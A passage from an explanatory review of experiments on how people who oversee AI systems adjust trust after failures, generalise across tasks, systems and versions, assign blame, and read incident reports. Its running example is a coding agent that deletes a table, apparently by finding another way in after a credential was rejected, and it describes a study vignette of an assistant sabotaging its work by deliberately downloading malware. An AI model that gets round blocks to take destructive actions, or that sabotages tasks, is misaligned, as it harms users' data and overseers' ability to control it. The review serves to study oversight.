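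Participants' ratings of the AI's accuracy changed only about half as much as the Bayesian benchmark, which was based on their own predictions of how one right or wrong answer would change their minds. Overseers may therefore react less to a failure than they predict when asked.

Participants let the AI answer more often when they rated it as more accurate, and less often when they felt confident in themselves. They also carried beliefs from one task to the next, so someone who finished a task rating the AI 10 points higher than another participant began the next task rating it about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset between tasks as the rational standard. That seems too strict, because the same assistant appeared to be doing all three tasks and participants could not know that the researchers had set its accuracy separately for each. Carrying over some of their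 earlier belief was sensible, although it misled them here.

Changes also varied a lot around the average, since about two-thirds of the ratings did not move at all. In their reanalysis, Biswas and colleagues found that the ratings that did move changed by an average of 0.949 of the benchmark. That figure is inflated because it includes only the occasions when a rating moved, and the researchers warn against taking it to mean that people mostly ignore feedback and otherwise learn almost perfectly.

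The paper also gives two possible explanations for ratings that did not change. Participants may have had enough experience with the AI that one more failure barely changed their belief, or they may have become bored with moving the slider. If a participant thinks the AI is right 60% of the time and gives that belief the weight of ten past cases, one failure should lower it to 54.5%. If the belief has the weight of 20 cases, the same failure should lower it only to 57.1%, and a person who answers in round tens would report 60% again. Ratings changed in about 37% of the first three trials of a task and around 30% of the later ones, which fits both explanations equally well.

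Rounding is unlikely to explain everything, though. Participants whose rating never moved in 30 trials had experienced surprises about as large as everyone else's. At the end of each task, their ratings were an average of 29.5 points away from the AI's true accuracy, compared with 21.1 points for the rest.

The ratings were more likely to change after a surprising outcome, and somewhat more so after a wrong answer than after an equally surprising right one. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, found something similar when 377 people judged whether a person in a photograph was over 21 and then saw an AI's recommendation. Recommendations barely changed a strong opinion when they confirmed it, but changed it much more when they contradicted it. The experiment measured beliefs about the photograph rather than the AI's reliability, but it suggests that people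 generally change their beliefs little in response to expected news.

### Confident mistakes and easy ones

A failure is more informative when it contradicts what the system indicated. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, tested whether people take this into account. In each of 50 rounds, they showed 200 online participants a cloud of moving dots, an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots, and the AI's stated confidence. Participants guessed whether the AI was right and then found out. The colours actually had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do better than chance only by learning how the AI's confidence related to its accuracy.

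Some participants had an overconfident AI, and others had an underconfident one. Both groups learned to correct for this, and by the last ten rounds they guessed right 87% and 88% of the time. Another group had an AI that was wrong more often when it was more confident. That group guessed right only 69% of the time, and 44% of its members never really learned the pattern.

Li and Steyvers fitted a learning model to these guesses, in which a person's general trust in the AI changes by a learning rate multiplied by the gap between the outcome and what the person expected. With the overconfident AI, the rate was 0.46 after wrong answers and 0.29 after right ones. With the underconfident AI, it was 0.14 after wrong answers and 0.51 after right ones. People learned most from whichever outcome best revealed the AI's bias, and did not always react more strongly to errors than to successes.

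The model's surprise term also gives extra weight to confident mistakes. Suppose a participant thinks the overconfident AI is right 65% of the time when it reports 50% confidence. If it then gets wrong an answer that the participant thought 90% likely to be right, that estimate falls to about 55%. If the participant had thought the answer only 50% likely to be right, the estimate falls to about 60%. These figures are calculated from the model's equation and fitted rate, so they are only as accurate as the model, whose predictions matched 75% of participants' decisions. The overconfident AI typically reported around 50% confidence in its wrong answers, compared with about 27% for the well-calibrated AI, so its errors were overconfident but typically not near-certain.

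One might expect mistakes on easy tasks to do similar damage, because they suggest that a system can't be trusted with anything. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested this with 577 US adults and an AI tool that drew diagrams from written instructions. Participants watched ten attempts, with one, three or five failures on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. They then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a 50-cent reward for each success.

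The average bid fell with more failures, from 27 cents after one to 24 after three and 21 after five. People bid about the same whether the failures were on easy diagrams (23 cents) or hard ones (25 cents), and chance could easily produce a gap that small. But when a questionnaire asked how useful they expected AI to be, their ratings changed less favourably after failures on easy diagrams. Anthis and colleagues point to two earlier studies in which people also judged a system less accurate after it failed at something easy. Failures on easy tasks may therefore affect what people say about AI more than what they will pay to use it.

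The equal bids may have been correct. Both groups saw the same number of failures, so someone who cared only about the tool's average success rate should have bid the same in both. But the number of failures seems to have affected the bids too little. If the tool's success rate falls from 90% to 50%, the expected value of a chance at 50 cents falls by 20 cents, from 45 to 25. The bids fell by only six cents. Some of that caution is reasonable, because ten attempts should not erase everything a person already believed about AI. Participants also had to write their own instructions for the new diagrams, so their bids partly reflected doubts about their own ability. Still, the result fits the conservative updating that Biswas and colleagues found.

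### Why some people abandon a better system

In the best-known experiments on this subject, reported in *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to predict real outcomes, such as how well MBA students had done or how many airline passengers had left each US state. Some participants first watched an algorithm make forecasts, some watched a human, and others watched both or neither. All of them then chose whether their earnings would depend on the algorithm's future forecasts or the human's.

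In *Algorithm Aversion*, participants who watched an algorithm make forecasts lost confidence in it and were less likely to choose it over a human whose forecasts were worse. This held even for those who had seen the algorithm beat the human. Participants also lost confidence in the algorithm faster than in a human who made the same mistake. These results are hard to reconcile with people changing their beliefs half as much as they should, or continuing to use a diagnostic aid and checking it a little more.

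The experiments differed in what a doubtful participant could do and in what the researchers measured.

| Experiment | What participants could do if they doubted the system | Main measure |
|---|---|---|
| Bahner and colleagues | Check the readings and diagnose the fault themselves | Checking and errors |
| Reichenbach and colleagues | Check the readings and reject the diagnosis | Trust, checking and errors |
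| Biswas and colleagues | Answer the question themselves | Rated accuracy and choice |
| Anthis and colleagues | Bid less, and perhaps not use the tool | Size of the bid |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Choose a human forecaster instead | Confidence and choice |

The choice of measure accounts for some of the conflict. Suppose someone thinks an algorithm is right 72% of the time and a human 70%. If watching the algorithm fail lowers the first figure to 69%, that three-point drop is enough to make them choose the human instead. The reaction would look large in an experiment that recorded only choices and small in one that recorded only beliefs. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Dietvorst and colleagues also found that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a human, and a threshold for switching choices doesn't explain that.

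The alternatives people had to trusting the system probably matter more. The students with the life-support system could test a diagnosis in seconds and keep using the aid. Nobody can check a forecast this way before the outcome is known, so someone who loses confidence in the forecaster can only replace it. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, ran three further studies and found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. Some of the earlier rejection was therefore a response to having to use the algorithm's forecasts unchanged or not at all. An engineer who can read each command before approving it is closer to the students with the aid, while a manager deciding whether to ban a coding agent is closer to the people choosing a forecaster.

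Severity might explain the rest, but these experiments can't show it because none of them varied how much harm a failure did. Anthis and colleagues varied how easy the failed task was, and Li and Steyvers varied how confident the AI was. The number of visible failures may be a better explanation. A forecast of passenger numbers is nearly always off by some amount, so a person who watches an algorithm make these forecasts sees it err repeatedly. By contrast, the students in the long sessions of the 2010 experiment saw at most one failure in 21 diagnoses before the final one.

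To settle whether people overreact or underreact to AI failures, an experiment would have to show all participants the same failures, randomly assign who may check the system, who may adjust its output and who may only replace it, and record beliefs as well as choices. Until someone runs that experiment, both claims can be true, for different responses and situations.

### How far the laboratory resembles the job

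The participants were engineering students or paid online volunteers, and most had little experience with the system before it failed. The students in the simulations practised for hours, but the median participant in Li and Steyvers' study finished all 50 rounds in about nine minutes. An overseer with months of experience has more evidence for what they already believe and should usually change their mind less after one failure, so a single failure probably had a larger effect in these experiments than it would on such an overseer.

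Participants also found out about failures quickly. Biswas and colleagues displayed the correct answer after every trial, as did Li and Steyvers, and in the life-support simulation the warning light stayed red after a wrong repair. These experiments show what people learn from failures they know about, but an overseer gets no such feedback when a coding agent's mistake passes every available check.

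Failures in these experiments were also frequent. The scripted assistant in Biswas and colleagues' experiment was wrong in 10% to 70% of cases, depending on the task. An overseer whose system fails once in 1,000 tasks has to stay alert through long stretches in which checking finds no errors, and none of the sessions was long enough to reproduce that.

The low stakes could distort the results in either direction. The students received a fixed fee whether or not the simulated crew had air, and a correct guess about the dots earned one cent. With a real database at risk, people might check each command more carefully, or they might stop relying on the agent after a single loss of data.

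The hardest limitation to overcome in these experiments is their short duration. Manzey and colleagues point out that habits of relying on automation usually develop over months and years, which laboratory experiments have to compress into hours. In their sessions, more careful checking outlasted the drop in trust for about two hours. They did not measure whether it would have lasted until the following week.

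## Experiments on what people infer about other tasks, systems and versions

The deletion gives the engineer evidence about one agent, running on one version of its model, doing one clean-up task. Most later decisions will be about other cases, such as the same agent moving a database, another company's agent, or next month's version. The engineer has to infer which of these share the weakness. An engineer who generalizes too little will not check for the next failure, and one who generalizes too much will waste time on checks or give up a system that works.

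People can generalize too little or too much from their experience with a system. Students in a study by Bahner and colleagues learned to look for missed alarms but not for wrong diagnoses, while participants in a study by Biswas and colleagues carried part of their belief from one task to the next. Other researchers have measured such inferences directly.

### From one task to another

In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) made the first large measurement of how people go from seeing an AI answer one question to expecting it to get another right or wrong. They call this the "human generalisation function". In each trial, a person recruited online estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise the estimate. They collected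 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 tasks in two standard sets of AI tests.

For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people did not revise their estimate. The researchers therefore used the early responses to pick pairs more likely to change people's minds, so the full collection can't show how often people generalise in ordinary use.

The changes were fairly predictable. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict from the text of the two questions whether an estimate would change. Given one pair of questions that changed people's estimates and one that didn't, BERT would pick the right one about 81% of the time. A rule based only on whether the model's answer was correct would be right 60% of the time, and adding whether both questions came from the same task would raise that to 69%. BERT also predicted more changes after wrong answers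 than after right ones.

These inferences can make a more capable model perform worse in practice. Vafa and colleagues give the example of one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a person who sees it solve a multivariable problem may also give it single-variable problems, and it will then fail more often than the first model, which people don't use for calculus.

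To test whether this happens with real models, the researchers compared eight of them, using BERT to estimate what people would believe. They scored how well those beliefs matched each model's actual answers. For a user who would rely on a model that seemed at least 50% likely to be right, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569 out of 1, and the much smaller Alpaca scored worst, at 0.466. For a user who required 99%, Alpaca scored higher than GPT-4, at 0.392 compared with 0.379.

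The reversal is weak evidence that GPT-4 would do more harm. At the 99% threshold, the score depends almost entirely on how much people would doubt a model's ability to answer the questions it gets wrong. By this measure, people would have given GPT-4 roughly a 62% chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong, compared with 61% for Alpaca. The sample was only 500 pairs of questions, so chance could explain a gap that small. The score also barely reflects how many wrong answers a model gives, and GPT-4 presumably gave far fewer. A safer conclusion is that people were about equally bad at predicting the errors of all eight models, so greater capability did not make errors easier to predict.

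All eight models are now out of date, and nobody seems to have replicated the work on current ones. People's expectations have probably changed too, since many more people now use AI every day.

### Judging an AI by what people find hard

People may guess wrong partly because they expect an AI to struggle with the same things they do. Dreyfuss and Raux tested this with 414 school mathematics problems in *Human Learning about AI* (2024). People solved 67% of them and ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82%, but ChatGPT was no more likely to fail the problems that people found hard.

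In one experiment, 911 participants predicted whether ChatGPT would solve a problem, saw it succeed or fail at another, and then predicted again. Another 222 did the same for a randomly chosen person. Participants expected ChatGPT to do worse on problems that people find harder, though the effect was about half as strong as it was for a person. They lost more confidence when it failed an easy problem than a hard one, and gained more when it solved a hard problem than an easy one. This pattern of updating makes sense for people, because someone who can't add is unlikely to manage algebra, but it didn't help predict how ChatGPT would do.

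Practice did not always correct the mistake. In a smaller experiment, participants chose 60 times between a human and an AI and saw whether their choice had succeeded. The AI succeeded 66% of the time on both sets of problems, while humans succeeded 78% of the time on one set and 23% on the other. The best policy was therefore to use the AI only for the problems that humans found hard. When the AI had a name and a human-like manner, 34% of participants ended up choosing it for both sets, which lowered their chance of success on the easier set by 12 percentage points. When the researchers presented the AI as a plain black box, 15% did so. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the result matters for overseers because many coding agents also have names and write in the first person.

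Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar effect with Dewey, a real chatbot that answers parents' questions. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its mistakes, chosen from pairs of answers that other parents had rated as equally useless. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install one is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a stranger one. Parents who saw the stranger mistakes lost more trust, and 39% of them chose to receive a link to the chatbot, compared with 49% of those who saw the more understandable ones. Only about 6 parents in the first group and 15 in the second went on to use it.

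Dreyfuss and Raux argue that the parents overreacted, because Dewey was highly accurate overall. But equally useless answers can reveal different faults. Advice on installing a car seat suggests that Dewey missed a detail, while advice on baby food suggests that it may have misread the whole question. A parent who didn't know Dewey's overall record had some reason to worry more about the baby food advice.

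The finding seems to conflict with Anthis and colleagues' result that people bid about the same for an AI tool after it failed at easy tasks as after it failed at hard ones. Their participants saw the attempts in order of difficulty, which made it easy to see where the tool failed. People may judge an AI by how hard tasks are for humans mainly when they have little other information. In an exploratory analysis, Anthis and colleagues found signs that failures at easy tasks mattered more to people who rarely or never follow content about AI.

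Expertise may reduce the effect too. In four experiments, Müller-Trede, Sajons and Shvartsman found that people relied less on algorithms after seeing "blatant" mistakes, which even people with little expertise confidently recognise. Increasing participants' expertise weakened this reaction in one of the experiments. Professional overseers may therefore react less strongly to an absurd error than online volunteers do.

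People also expect an AI to make the choices a person would make. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose on a user's behalf, and their average predictions were closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. An engineer who expects an agent to stop when a credential is rejected, because a careful colleague would, may be making the same mistake.

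### From one system to others

Poor performance by one algorithm can also make people less willing to use other, unrelated ones. *One Bad Apple* (Richardson, Sachin and Schecter, 2024) found this in an experiment with several algorithm-assisted tasks, according to a summary by Biswas and colleagues. The proposed explanation is that people lose confidence in what they and an algorithm can achieve together. If that is right, telling an overseer that another system has a different design might not help, because the doubt is partly about working with algorithms in general.

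In *Algorithmic Transference* (2023), Longoni, Cian and Kyung described AI and human failures in public services, such as the allocation of benefits, to 3,724 participants across 13 studies. Participants generalised an AI's failure to other AI systems more than they generalised a person's failure to other people. Longoni and colleagues attribute this to participants seeing AI systems as more alike than people are.

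*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) studied judgments of character instead of competence. In each of two studies, about 700 people read about a human or AI assistant at work. Some read that the assistant had deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, and others read that it had downloaded ordinary software and done its job. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how readily the assistant and its kind in general would act immorally.

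| Group rated | After ordinary conduct | After sabotage | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | +1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | +0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | +1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | +0.10 |

The first study's difference between chatbot and human assistants could be chance, but the second study's difference between AIs and humans in general is much too large for that. Even after the sabotage, though, participants rated AIs in general as less likely to act immorally than humans. The double standard is in how much one case changed their judgement, and some of that may be reasonable. People have met thousands of humans, so one more case of misconduct adds almost nothing to what they know, whereas they know much less about AIs. These were also moral judgements about a fictional assistant, and an overseer might react differently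 to a real system's mistakes.

In the second study, ratings of the AI assistant itself rose by 2.79 points, so about two-fifths of the change carried over to AIs in general. The right share depends on how likely other systems are to have the same fault. Suppose the engineer used to expect 1% of tasks with a rejected credential to go wrong and now expects 9%. If another product has a one-in-four chance of sharing the fault, its expected rate is 3% (0.25 × 9% + 0.75 × 1%), so a quarter of the change should carry over. If both products run on the same model and the fault lies in the model, nearly all of the change should carry over.

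The cause of the incident is therefore a better guide than the label "AI". The same deletion could justify quite different inferences.

| Cause of the deletion | Where the same problem is likely | Where it is less likely |
|---|---|---|
| The model tends to look for another way in when a system blocks it | Other products on that model, and other tasks in which something may block the agent | Agents that cannot reach any other token |
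| One product's instructions tell the agent to finish without asking | Other teams using that product | Other products on the same model |
| The token allows far more than the task needs | Any agent holding a similar token, whatever its model | Agents with narrow tokens |
| An old setting points a test task at live data | Other tasks that use the setting | Teams with separate test systems |

Two products with different names may run on the same model, and an overseer who doesn't know this will generalise too little. Manoli and colleagues asked only about broad groups, so their results can't show whether people would make an exception for an AI they knew ran on a different model.

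### Which of several AI advisers was at fault

When several AI systems contribute to one result, an overseer also has to work out which of them caused a failure. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, with 26 people who each commanded a simulated carrier group in six naval battles. One AI adviser recommended how many of the player's five aircraft should defend their own carrier, and another recommended how many should attack the enemy's. Players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes. They could see a running score, but it did not show which earlier decision had caused the damage.

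The timing of the defence mattered most. Players generally scored better when they sent defenders late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser favoured sending several immediately. The timing of attacks mattered less, yet after a bad game, players who kept the same defence often switched from attacking early to attacking late, but did so much less after a good one. Players also tended to become more cautious overall after heavy losses, which was the wrong change for those already defending too early.

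Parakh and Feigh interpret this as misplaced blame, but they inferred it from how people played, not from what players said about the advisers. They acknowledge that players may have held back their attack simply to keep aircraft in reserve. The size of the effect is also uncertain because there were only 26 players. Still, many of them changed the part of their plan that mattered less and left the main problem alone.

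An overseer of a team of agents has a similar problem. One agent might plan a clean-up, another list the tables to remove and a third run the commands. If the overseer hears about a wrongly deleted table from a customer hours later, they will naturally suspect the agent that ran the command, but that agent may have correctly followed a wrong list. Suppose the list is wrong in four tasks out of 100 and the command doesn't match the list in one. Checking every command against the list would prevent only about a fifth of the failures.

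Blame may be harder to assign in such a team than in the game, because the agents pass work to each other, while the two advisers made separate recommendations. A record of what each agent received and produced would help. The engineer could then rerun the task in a safe copy with a corrected list and see whether the deletion still happened.

### When the version changes

An update can make a correct mental model wrong, even if the new version is better. Bansal and colleagues' Marvin game can illustrate this. Workers gain four cents for accepting a correct judgement from Marvin and lose 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. If Marvin were wrong about all the small circles, which make up 10 of every 100 objects, and right about everything else, a worker who had learned this would override Marvin on small circles and earn 360 cents per 100 objects.

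An update could fix the small circles but make Marvin wrong about large squares, which make up 5 of every 100 objects. Marvin's accuracy would rise from 90% to 95%. But a worker who kept the old habit would still override Marvin on the small circles and would now accept five wrong judgements, so earnings would fall to 260 cents. A worker who knew about the change would earn 380 cents. Existing users are safest when an update adds no mistakes on cases the old version got right, and overall accuracy doesn't measure this.

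In the game, feedback after every round would reveal both changes, but an engineer who now does all deletions by hand would never see that the new version handles them correctly. Discounting the old record would make the engineer less certain but wouldn't show where the new version fails.

People may not notice from ordinary use that a version has become worse. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) examined how people's impressions of a language model changed after they had worked with it. The changes depended on whether the model had met their expectations and on how their own confidence in the task had changed. Their performance on the task barely predicted the changes. The finding is not about comparisons between versions, but it suggests that users could be pleased with a well-advertised update that does worse work. Organisations therefore shouldn't rely on satisfaction ratings to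 detect such a decline.

Showing people how an agent has changed can help them choose between versions, if the examples are well chosen. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people correct an agent that collected coloured balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each round of corrections, they offered participants a new version of the agent. One group saw the old and new versions play the board on which they had made the corrections. Another saw them play the board where the two versions' scores differed most. Both groups then chose which version to keep.

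When the new version was worse on average across 18 boards, people who had seen the most revealing board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who had seen the original board. The researchers had told everyone that updates could make the agent worse, but this general warning was evidently not enough. Many people who saw the original board may still have judged what they saw correctly, because an update can improve play on one board and worsen it on most others. When the task was to judge a helpful update on the original board alone, people who had seen that board were correct 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for those who had seen the most revealing board.

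People's ratings of the demonstrations barely reflected this. Both groups were about equally satisfied, and those who had seen the original board felt they better understood how their corrections had changed the agent. A third group was told only that the agent had changed and couldn't reject the update, so the study can't show whether a notice alone helps people judge an update.

An engineer who reruns only the task that caused the deletion is in much the same position as the people who saw the original board. The new version may pass that test but be worse at other things. Solomon and colleagues could pick the most revealing board because they already knew both versions' scores on every board, which an overseer usually doesn't. An overseer can instead run both versions on a few hundred logged tasks in a safe copy of the system and look closely at the tasks where the versions act differently.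 This doesn't require knowing the right answers in advance, but it will miss any mistake that both versions make.

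## Experiments on how incident reports change readers' judgements

An engineer at another company will usually learn of the deletion by reading about it. They can't rerun the task or question the people involved, so their beliefs depend on what the report includes and how it presents the events. Researchers in industrial safety, disaster preparedness and the psychology of memory have given people different accounts of an event, usually a dropped tool, a hurricane or a fire, and compared their judgements. No published experiment appears to have given working overseers different reports of an AI incident and then measured how they checked their own systems.

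### One accident, three reports

In *Accident Report Interpretation*, Heraghty, Dekker and Rae (2018) tested whether the style of a report affects what readers want done. They used an accident on a London construction site, where a fitter tightening bolts on a tank knocked a 3.8-kilogram tool through a gap in the scaffolding. It fell 16 metres and landed about three metres from another crew, injuring nobody. The researchers recruited 93 staff from three construction companies, including engineers, managers and safety advisers. Each person read one of three reports of the accident, chosen at random, and proposed three actions to prevent a repeat.

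The first version was the real report with the names changed. It described the events in order, and four of its six listed factors concerned what the crews had missed, left unsaid or failed to use, such as the tool straps in one fitter's bag. The second version gave a one-paragraph summary, then listed the strengths and weaknesses of five parts of the work, including the morning briefing and the equipment. The third presented the accounts of the people involved in their own words, even where they disagreed, and listed the constraints they had mentioned. Two coders, working blind, sorted the proposals into those aimed at individuals and those aimed at the workplace or its procedures.

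| Report | Proposals aimed at individuals | Proposals to punish someone |
|---|---|---|
| Linear story | 27 (27.55%) | 4 |
| Systems analysis | 8 (8%) | 0 |
| Multiple accounts | 5 (5.15%) | 0 |

One of the four punishments was the immediate dismissal of the whole mechanical crew. Most proposals aimed at individuals were milder, such as retraining. Nearly three-quarters of the proposals from readers of the linear report concerned the workplace or its procedures. The statistical test treated every proposal as independent, although each reader made about three. But the gap is large enough that chance would be unlikely to explain it even if each reader had made the same kind of proposal three times.

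The reports also contained different facts, which makes it harder to say what caused the gap. In the multiple-accounts version, for example, both fitters said that managers would use the risk-assessment form against them if something went wrong. A reader who knows this has a good reason to change the form instead of retraining the fitters, whatever the style of the report. Heraghty and colleagues acknowledge the problem but argue that style and content are hard to separate in practice, since an author who wants a single clear story will leave out whatever doesn't fit. Their argument is reasonable for an organisation choosing a report template, but it is less useful to an author who already has a fixed set of facts, because the experiment doesn't show that rearranging those facts would change readers' judgements.

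Experiments that change only the wording have had mixed results. Heraghty and colleagues took their idea from Thibodeau and Boroditsky, who described crime in a fictional city as either a beast or a virus. Readers proposed more law enforcement after the "beast" version and more social reform after the "virus" version. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) found no such effect in a follow-up. The facts a report leaves out may therefore matter more than its wording.

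The construction study also can't show which proposals would have prevented another accident, and retraining is sometimes the right answer. But readers can only propose fixes for problems they know about, and a linear report on the deletion might never mention the token's permissions.

### From "if only" to "user error"

People often make sense of an accident by imagining how it might not have happened. They tend to change one thing in the story, and they usually find it easier to imagine a person acting differently than to imagine a different machine or work schedule. In *Choosing remedies after accidents*, Morris, Moore and Sim (1999) proposed that this first "if only" thought determines which remedy people choose.

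In a pilot study, 54 students read a story about an accident at a lawn-mower factory. After a change to the assembly line, mowers no longer arrived at a steady pace, and experienced workers began reaching up the line to start on the next one early. One of them lost his balance and knocked a mower onto some expensive instruments. The students rated two remedies, changing the workers and changing their environment, on whether each would solve the problem completely, last, and work by itself. Only 13% rated changing the workers more highly. Half the students also read that similar accidents had happened before the line changed, which weakens the case against the new line, but this made no detectable difference to the ratings.

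Another 58 management students first completed a sentence beginning "If only" and then chose a remedy. Of these students, 47% wrote about the worker reaching up the line, and 56% of that group chose a remedy aimed at the workers, compared with 13% of those who wrote about the assembly line. But students who already blamed the worker might have given both answers for that reason, so this result alone doesn't show that the "If only" thought influenced the choice of remedy.

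A further experiment randomly assigned 62 students to complete "If only the worker", complete "If only the assembly line", or complete neither. All of them then rated both remedies. Changing the workers was rated higher by 24% of the first group, 9% of the second and 12% of the third. When Morris and colleagues reversed the order for another 73 students, prompting a remedy first had no detectable effect on their "if only" thoughts. These results support the idea that the thought shapes the remedy, but the effect was modest. Each group in the first experiment had only about 20 people, and the difference between the worker group and the group that wrote nothing could easily be chance.

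In the deletion, readers can easily imagine the engineer withholding approval ("if only the engineer had read the command"). They may find it nearly as easy to imagine the agent acting differently ("if only it had stopped and asked"). Readers who focus on the engineer might propose training for engineers, and those who focus on the agent might propose another model, but either change would leave the token able to delete live tables. Nobody seems to have tested how readers divide such thoughts between a person and an AI agent.

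If the report blames user error because the engineer approved a command without reading it, a reader may count the task as one in which the agent worked properly. When an agent makes one deletion in 20 tasks where a credential was rejected, the uniform-prior estimate of its failure rate is 9.1%. If the reader attributes the deletion to the engineer instead, the estimate falls to 1/22, or 4.5%. The error grows as reports accumulate. If four companies have the same record and all blame the user, a reader who combines their reports will estimate 1/82, or 1.2%, instead of the correct 5/82, or 6.1%.

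The engineer may well have made a mistake, but the agent did too, and the harm required both mistakes. In Anthropic's seeded test, reviewers let through about 86% of dangerous commands. If the agent issues a wrong deletion in 9.1% of tasks with a rejected credential and reviewers miss 86% of those, about 7.8% of such tasks will end in a wrong deletion. Training that halved the reviewers' miss rate would reduce this to about 3.9%, while removing the token's permission to delete would reduce it to zero.

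Longoni and colleagues found that people generalise less from a person's failure than from an AI's. Readers who accept "user error" as the explanation for an incident may therefore not conclude that they could make the same mistake, and might learn nothing about either the agent or their own checking.

Report authors sometimes have reasons to prefer one "if only" over another. In a review of research on "if only" thoughts, Byrne (2016) notes that people use them to excuse poor results and manage impressions, including in accident safety reports. For example, the vendor of a coding agent has an interest in a report concluding that the customer should have followed the vendor's guidance.

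An easy precaution would be to ask readers to rate both a change to people and a change to the system before they recommend anything. In the lawn-mower studies, 12% to 13% of students who rated both remedies without an "if only" prompt preferred to change the workers, compared with 36% of the management students, who had written an "if only" sentence and then made a free choice. The groups also differed in other ways, so rating both remedies may not explain the whole gap.

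### Near misses told as escapes

The dropped tool was a near miss, and people often find near misses reassuring. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers count such events as successes and feel safer as a result. In one of their experiments, participants judged a manager whose project had succeeded, failed, or escaped failure through luck. The manager's decisions were the same in each case, but participants rated the lucky manager much closer to the successful one than to the one who had failed.

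In a second experiment, students made daily decisions about driving a simulated vehicle whose wheels could be damaged, and their payment depended on the results. Dillon and Tinsley gave everyone the same failure data, but gave one group an extra paragraph about an earlier near miss. That group took more risks, so the paragraph seems to have made the same odds feel less dangerous.

Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security* describes a later study of floods and hurricanes in which both the public and experts in risk and natural disasters bought less flood insurance after a near miss, and some bought none. They were also less willing to evacuate from a hurricane if they had escaped an earlier one by chance.

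The effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. In *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people made riskier choices when they saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this and encouraged more precautions. The pattern held for decisions about evacuating a home, taking a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season and drilling for oil in deep water, and across levels of expertise.

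An account that stresses vulnerability may only cancel the false reassurance, without making people more careful than they would otherwise have been. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, included a group that read about no near miss. People who read about a harmless near miss were less likely to protect themselves from a hurricane than either this group or people who read about a near miss with obvious bad consequences. The version with bad consequences also contained an extra fact, so comparing the two near-miss versions, like comparing the construction reports, doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

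There are several explanations for the false reassurance. *Close encounters*, Dillon's summary of this research for disaster planners, proposes that a near miss changes how bad people expect the consequences to be, but not how likely they think the event is. In the 2015 experiment, people who had read about a harmless escape were more optimistic in general, which partly explained why they took fewer precautions. *Construal level theory and risky decision making following near‐miss events* (Kirshner, 2021) attributes the risky choices to neglect of base rates, meaning that people give too much weight to the details of one case and too little to how often such events turn out badly. More than one of these explanations could be true. If Dillon is right, repeating the probability of a failure won't do much to correct readers, so a report should also describe what the failure could have destroyed.

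These findings may not carry over fully to AI incidents, because readers start with different knowledge. People on a coast already know that hurricanes come, so they learn little from a lucky escape, and their caution should stay roughly where it was. An overseer who reads that an agent deleted an unused table may not have known that it could delete the wrong table. Suppose they thought that 1% of tasks with a rejected credential would end in a wrong deletion, giving that estimate as much weight as 20 past cases, and that half of wrong deletions would do harm. The near miss raises their estimate of the rate of wrong deletions from 1% to 5.7%. Even if it also lowers their estimate of the share that do harm from 50% to 33%, the expected rate of harm rises from 0.5% to 1.9% of these tasks, almost four times what it was.

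The report on such an event could read, "The agent deleted an unused copy of a table, and no customer lost any data." It could also read, "The agent deleted a table without checking whether anyone used it. The table happened to be a copy, but the same token also gave access to the live database." Both versions are true, but the second gives readers the fact they need to judge what might happen next time.

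An incident is reported only if someone first recognises it as worth reporting. According to Design World, a study of NASA co-written by the business professor Peter Madsen found that staff recognised more near misses when leaders emphasised safety relative to other goals and when the project's significance was clear.

### When the first explanation turns out to be wrong

Early accounts of incidents are often wrong, and people may keep using them after a correction. In *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (Johnson and Seifert, 1994), participants read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a storage closet, and a later one said that the closet had been empty. When asked questions such as what might have caused the explosions, many participants still referred to the paint and gas, even though they remembered the correction.

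In these experiments, participants who read the correction straight after the error relied on the error about as much as those who read the correction later, even though they had less time to build on it. Participants who came across the same materials, but with no suggestion that the materials had caused the fire, relied on them much less. Readers seem to have kept relying on the false information because without it they had no explanation for the fire.

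A correction worked better when it provided another cause. Participants referred to the paint and gas much less often when they learned both that the closet was empty and that investigators had found evidence of arson. Ecker, Lewandowsky and Tang (2010) found that it also helped to warn people beforehand, in detail, that they might keep relying on corrected information. A general reminder that people do not always check facts before publishing them helped less. Combining the detailed warning with an alternative cause helped more, but did not eliminate the effect.

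A company might announce that its agent deleted data because it ignored an instruction, and later withdraw that explanation. If the company then says only that the agent followed its instructions, readers still have no explanation for the deletion and may go on blaming the agent. The company would do better to add that an old setting had pointed a test task at live data, which would also let readers check their own settings.

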